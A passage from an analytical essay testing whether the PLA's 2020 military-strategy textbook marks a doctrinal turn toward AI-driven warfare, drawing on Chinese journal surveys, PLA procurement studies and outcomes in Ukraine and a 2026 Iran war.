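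However, Mayer discusses only the 2020 text, and identifying a turn requires comparing it with an earlier one. The studies that made this comparison found that an existing topic appeared in more of the book, while the structure stayed basically the same. The new section on China's future wars kept "informatized" in its name, and the new basic operational form was about coordinating domains. These details fit Wuthnow's reading better than Mayer's.

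Mayer's essay is also more cautious than its main claim suggests. It lists limited access to advanced chips, organizational resistance and unsolved problems with autonomy, and Mayer expects no decisive advantage in the short term. The essay describes the book as "less an immediate leap than a doctrinal bet". Wuthnow could probably accept most of that, but the two still disagree about whether the bet was new in 2020 and how much the PLA had committed to it.

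2017 is a better date for the turn, if there was one. PLA NDU's revision covering intelligent technology came out that May, and "intelligentized war" began appearing in Chinese articles and newspapers at around the same time. Xi called for faster intelligentization in his congress report that October, so the textbook was not simply repeating him. Its writers may have seen internal guidance before the public did, or the idea may have spread from military scholars to the leadership, but the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

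The dispute matters to countries that might have to fight the PLA. Mayer argues that the 2020 book supports American investment in faster, AI-assisted command and Japan's spending on defences against automated systems. Both may be sensible whichever reading is right. But on the incremental reading, a PLA force in the 2020s would still depend mainly on the links between its sensors, headquarters and weapons, so jamming those links or destroying the satellites that carry them would remain among the most effective ways to weaken it.

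## Evidence from Chinese journals, military purchasing and recent wars

If the PLA was turning towards AI, there should be signs of it in what officers write elsewhere, what units buy and how wars are now fought. Much of the English-language research on PLA writing and purchasing comes from CSET. Its reports study articles and purchases rather than the textbooks, so they test the 2020 book only indirectly.

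### What Chinese military writers expect from AI

PLA writers disagreed about intelligentized war when the 2020 textbook came out. Masashi Iida surveyed the debate in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (on how the PLA sees AI's military impact), which Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) published in October 2020. Iida drew mostly on PLA Daily articles from 2018 to early 2020.

Iida found nobody arguing that AI would have little effect on war. The writers disagreed over whether intelligentized war would break with informatized war or grow out of it. Li Minghai of the PLA National Defense University expected a break. He argued that each way of producing goods has its own way of fighting, so an economy in which machines do the thinking will bring a new kind of war. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry Academy called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war.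 Iida attributed the disagreement to different expectations of how far and how fast AI would improve.

The textbook by Xiao Tianliang's team includes both views. The forecast of dominance in Chapter 9 is close to Li's position, and Chapter 10 is close to Ren and Jing's.

A second PLA NDU writer in the survey, Li Shijiang, also stressed the break. Yuan Yi of AMS and two co-authors emphasized how mechanization, informatization and intelligentization complement one another. Three articles are far too few to show that the institutions differed, but they are consistent with the suspicion that PLA NDU was more enthusiastic about AI than AMS.

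In 2020 Iida saw no sign that the PLA was organizing or equipping units for intelligentized war, and expected it to focus for the time being on winning informatized local wars. The survey also cites another Japanese scholar, Ryo Asano, who observed that PLA theorists were enthusiastic about the idea but practitioners were much less so.

Specialist journals contain far more detail about what could go wrong. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 130 articles about military AI from 2020 to 2022, found in a Chinese academic database, and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12.

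| Obstacle | Typical complaint |
|---|---|
| Trust | Nobody can fully explain or predict what a neural network will do |
| Data | Some military records exist only on paper, and China has no recent combat to learn from |
| Cybersecurity | An enemy could corrupt the training data or take control of a system |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors lag behind the best foreign ones and perform poorly underwater |
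| Communications | Data links to drones are slow, fragile and easy to jam |
| Standards | Developers work in "scattered and chaotic conditions", so their systems do not fit together |
| Testing | Nobody can try out an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet |

Most of these complaints are about unfinished informatization. Software that can pick a destroyer out of merchant traffic is of little use if the satellite image arrives an hour late, or if the navy's computers cannot read the air force's data. The articles therefore support the textbook's decision to keep putting informatization first.

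The journal articles also make the textbook look less optimistic than its boldest forecast suggests. Their authors were generally hopeful too, and many thought AI gave China a chance to overtake the United States, but they had doubts about the present. Two researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, a claim Bresnick suspects is exaggerated. Xiao's team had described the whole field in much the same way.

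PLA NDU had deleted its warning about technology traps by August 2020, but PLA officers and engineers kept publishing doubts about AI for at least two more years, so the deletion is poor evidence that such doubts had become unwelcome.

The study has some limits as a measure of Chinese opinion. About 45% of the relevant articles discussed obstacles, but several of the search terms concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons and strategic stability, which probably drew in writers worried about risk. Bresnick also counted many recommendations as admissions of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer may call for better sensors simply because every navy wants them. The Chinese writers may also have known little about secret programmes. The study's notes do not cite *The Science of Military Strategy*, so the comparison with the textbook is not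 CSET's.

Several authors wrote that AI could not handle abstract concepts or reason on its own, which is no longer true of the best models. Their complaints about data and communications probably still hold, since a better model does not give China combat experience or stop an enemy from jamming a radio link. In the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) still single out integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization.

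### What the PLA has tried to buy

Purchasing records have an advantage over articles because they show what buyers committed to pay for. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. These included 18,354 public equipment contracts. They searched for 14 keywords such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 candidates and excluded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the public contracts.

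Autonomous vehicles accounted for 121 of the 343 contracts, intelligence and surveillance for 63, maintenance and logistics for 38, and information and electronic warfare for 29. The other 92 covered training, command, target recognition and other uses. The emphasis on vehicles matches the interest in drones in both textbooks, but it has the same weakness as the textbooks' argument, because Fedasiuk and colleagues counted ordinary off-the-shelf drones as AI-related and often could not tell from a contract whether software or a person would fly the aircraft. The categories are also approximate. When they had an AI research assistant sort the contracts, it agreed with them in only 62% of cases, even after they had revised some of their own labels.

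AI made up a larger share, 5%, of the equipment contracts that the PLA's service branches themselves awarded. The Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, awarded 65 AI contracts, the Ground Force 58 and the Navy 51. The Air Force awarded only 10 and the Rocket Force 4, though both may keep more of their purchases secret.

The PLA was already buying such equipment when the textbook came out in August 2020, in the middle of this period, so Xiao's team was at least partly describing an existing programme.

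CSET estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. Fedasiuk's team applied AI's 1.9% share of contracts to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. This assumes that AI contracts are as large as others, but they may well be smaller. The 205 AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total. The estimate also leaves out most research and secret projects, which is why the team calls it a floor. Since the first problem could make the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, $1.6 billion is best treated as a rough guess.

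*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives the most detailed recent picture. The researchers gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help identify and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves, looking for projects in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

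PLA units asked for:

- software that predicts unrest and political crises from news, social media and business data
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- tools that combine satellite, radar and video data to find and track ships and ground targets
- sonar software to detect submarines, where the United States has a large advantage
- algorithms to work out satellites' orbits and detect changes in them
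- a deepfake system that draws on material in at least ten languages

The difference between the 343 contracts of 2020 and the 9,000 requests of 2023–24 is not evidence that Chinese military AI has grown 26-fold. The earlier study counted contracts awarded over eight months, while the later one counted requests over two years and used a different method to decide which were related to AI. Probasco and colleagues also do not give the total number of PLA requests, so nobody can work out whether AI's share has risen from 1.9%.

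A request also doesn't show that the PLA gained a working capability. A unit that asks for sonar software still has to find a supplier, receive something that works, connect it to its ships' sonars and train the crews, and it may fail at any of these steps. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials and that the PLA expected some to fail. The authors found no requests for major weapons and did not know whether any project led to a system that the PLA adopted. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their examples.

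Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence, because the buyer has at least chosen a supplier. CSET collected 2,857 AI-related award notices for a study published in September 2025. The notices list what the PLA ordered but don't show how well it works.

Most of the requests in the 2026 report would help the PLA collect, combine and use information. This again looks like AI supporting informatization, as in Chapter 10 of the textbook. But the pattern arises partly because Probasco and colleagues left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, so their evidence cannot test the forecast that intelligent machines will dominate the battlefield. They cite the 2020 textbook once, in their first note, for the statement that the PLA considers information the decisive element of modern war, and do not use it as a source on AI.

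In the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) describe a September 2025 parade at which the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. The parade is good evidence that these vehicles exist, but it doesn't show how they would cope with jamming.

The PLA has made practical preparations since 2020, when Iida looked for them and found none. By 2025 it had a range of unmanned weapons to display and was commissioning AI projects for nearly every part of its command and intelligence system. Xiao's team had told officers to develop these kinds of equipment. It is not known how much of the equipment works or how many units have it.

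### How the forecasts have fared

The PLA has not fought a war for over four decades, so its textbooks have to be tested against other countries' wars. Those wars can show whether the 2013 and 2020 editions were right about where warfare was going, but not how well the PLA would fight.

| Forecast | Edition | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned systems will partly replace soldiers | 2013 | Came true, though mostly with human pilots |
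| A war might begin in space or cyberspace | 2013 | Came true in Ukraine |
| The faster side will beat the slower one | 2013 | Attacks have become faster, but the effect on who wins is unclear |
| Paralysing an enemy's system will replace wearing it down | 2013 | Failed in Ukraine |
| War may become "unmanned, intangible, silent" | 2013 | Too vague to score |
| Wars will show more intelligentized features | 2020 | Too vague to score |
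| Unmanned weapons will revolutionize the form of war | 2013 | Not due until 2033 |
| Intelligent systems will dominate the battlefield | 2020 | Not yet due, and has no date |

The 2013 edition's clearest success is its forecast about unmanned systems. Small drones have become one of the main weapons on both sides in Ukraine, where they find targets, attack vehicles and carry supplies to positions that soldiers cannot safely reach. This happened well within the 10 to 20 years that the forecast covered.

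The team expected these weapons to be "highly automated" and intelligent, but most of the attack drones in Ukraine have had a pilot watching a video feed. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. Both sides have used an informatized remedy, a long fibre-optic cable connecting the two, and an intelligentized one, software that keeps the drone on its target for the last part of the flight. This mix fits the textbook's picture of AI entering a war that still depends on networks.

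In 2019, Lan Shunzheng, a Chinese think-tank researcher whom Iida quotes, predicted more specifically that cheap, mass-produced drones would make an enemy use up expensive weapons and spend heavily on defence. This has happened to Russia and Ukraine. Lan also expected AI to coordinate swarms of hundreds or even thousands of drones, but the war has provided much less evidence of this.

Russia hacked the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used, about an hour before its troops invaded in February 2022. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* was right that a war "might" start this way, but it deserves limited credit because it described only a possibility.

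The same war is also evidence against the team's theory of victory. Russia opened with the Viasat attack and missile strikes on air defences and command posts, but Ukraine's leaders kept control of their forces, and the fighting became a long war of attrition, which the team thought an informatized force could avoid. A defender of the theory could reply that Russia's forces were not very informatized in 2022 and that a more informatized force would have succeeded. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any failure to paralyse an enemy can be explained by saying the attacker was not informatized enough.

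The war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026 is a better test of AI in command. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an American targeting system built by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This fits the 2013 team's expectation that attacks would become faster, but the team measured speed differently, by counting the minutes between finding a target and hitting it. Planners may have prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war.

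The 2013 forecast left out such software. By 2019, however, Dong Jianmin was arguing in China National Defence News that commanders who relied on their own brains would decide too slowly, and that people and machines would have to decide together.

One of the American strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cited press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies there is evidence of a fault in its software, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the officials are right, the strike involved two dangers that the writers in Bresnick's sample had warned about, poor data and people trusting a machine too readily.

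Maven does not settle whether intelligent systems will dominate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose Claude model the system reportedly used, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every minute and a half. Even with many officers working in parallel, some approvals may have involved little independent judgement. Xiao's team did not define "dominate", so the same facts could support the view that software already dominated the choice of targets or that it only assisted.

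The forecasts marked as too vague have a similar problem. The forecast that war would become more "intelligentized" could hardly have failed, because almost any new drone or piece of targeting software would fit it. The 2013 phrase about unmanned, intangible and silent war is just as broad.

People still choose most targets, but this alone does not disprove the forecast of dominance. The 2013 team's horizon of 10 to 20 years, counted from 2020, would put the forecast's deadline between 2030 and 2040. Strong evidence for the forecast would be a war in which one side relied mainly on weapons that kept finding and attacking targets after losing contact with their operators, and beat a well-equipped opponent whose weapons still needed that contact.
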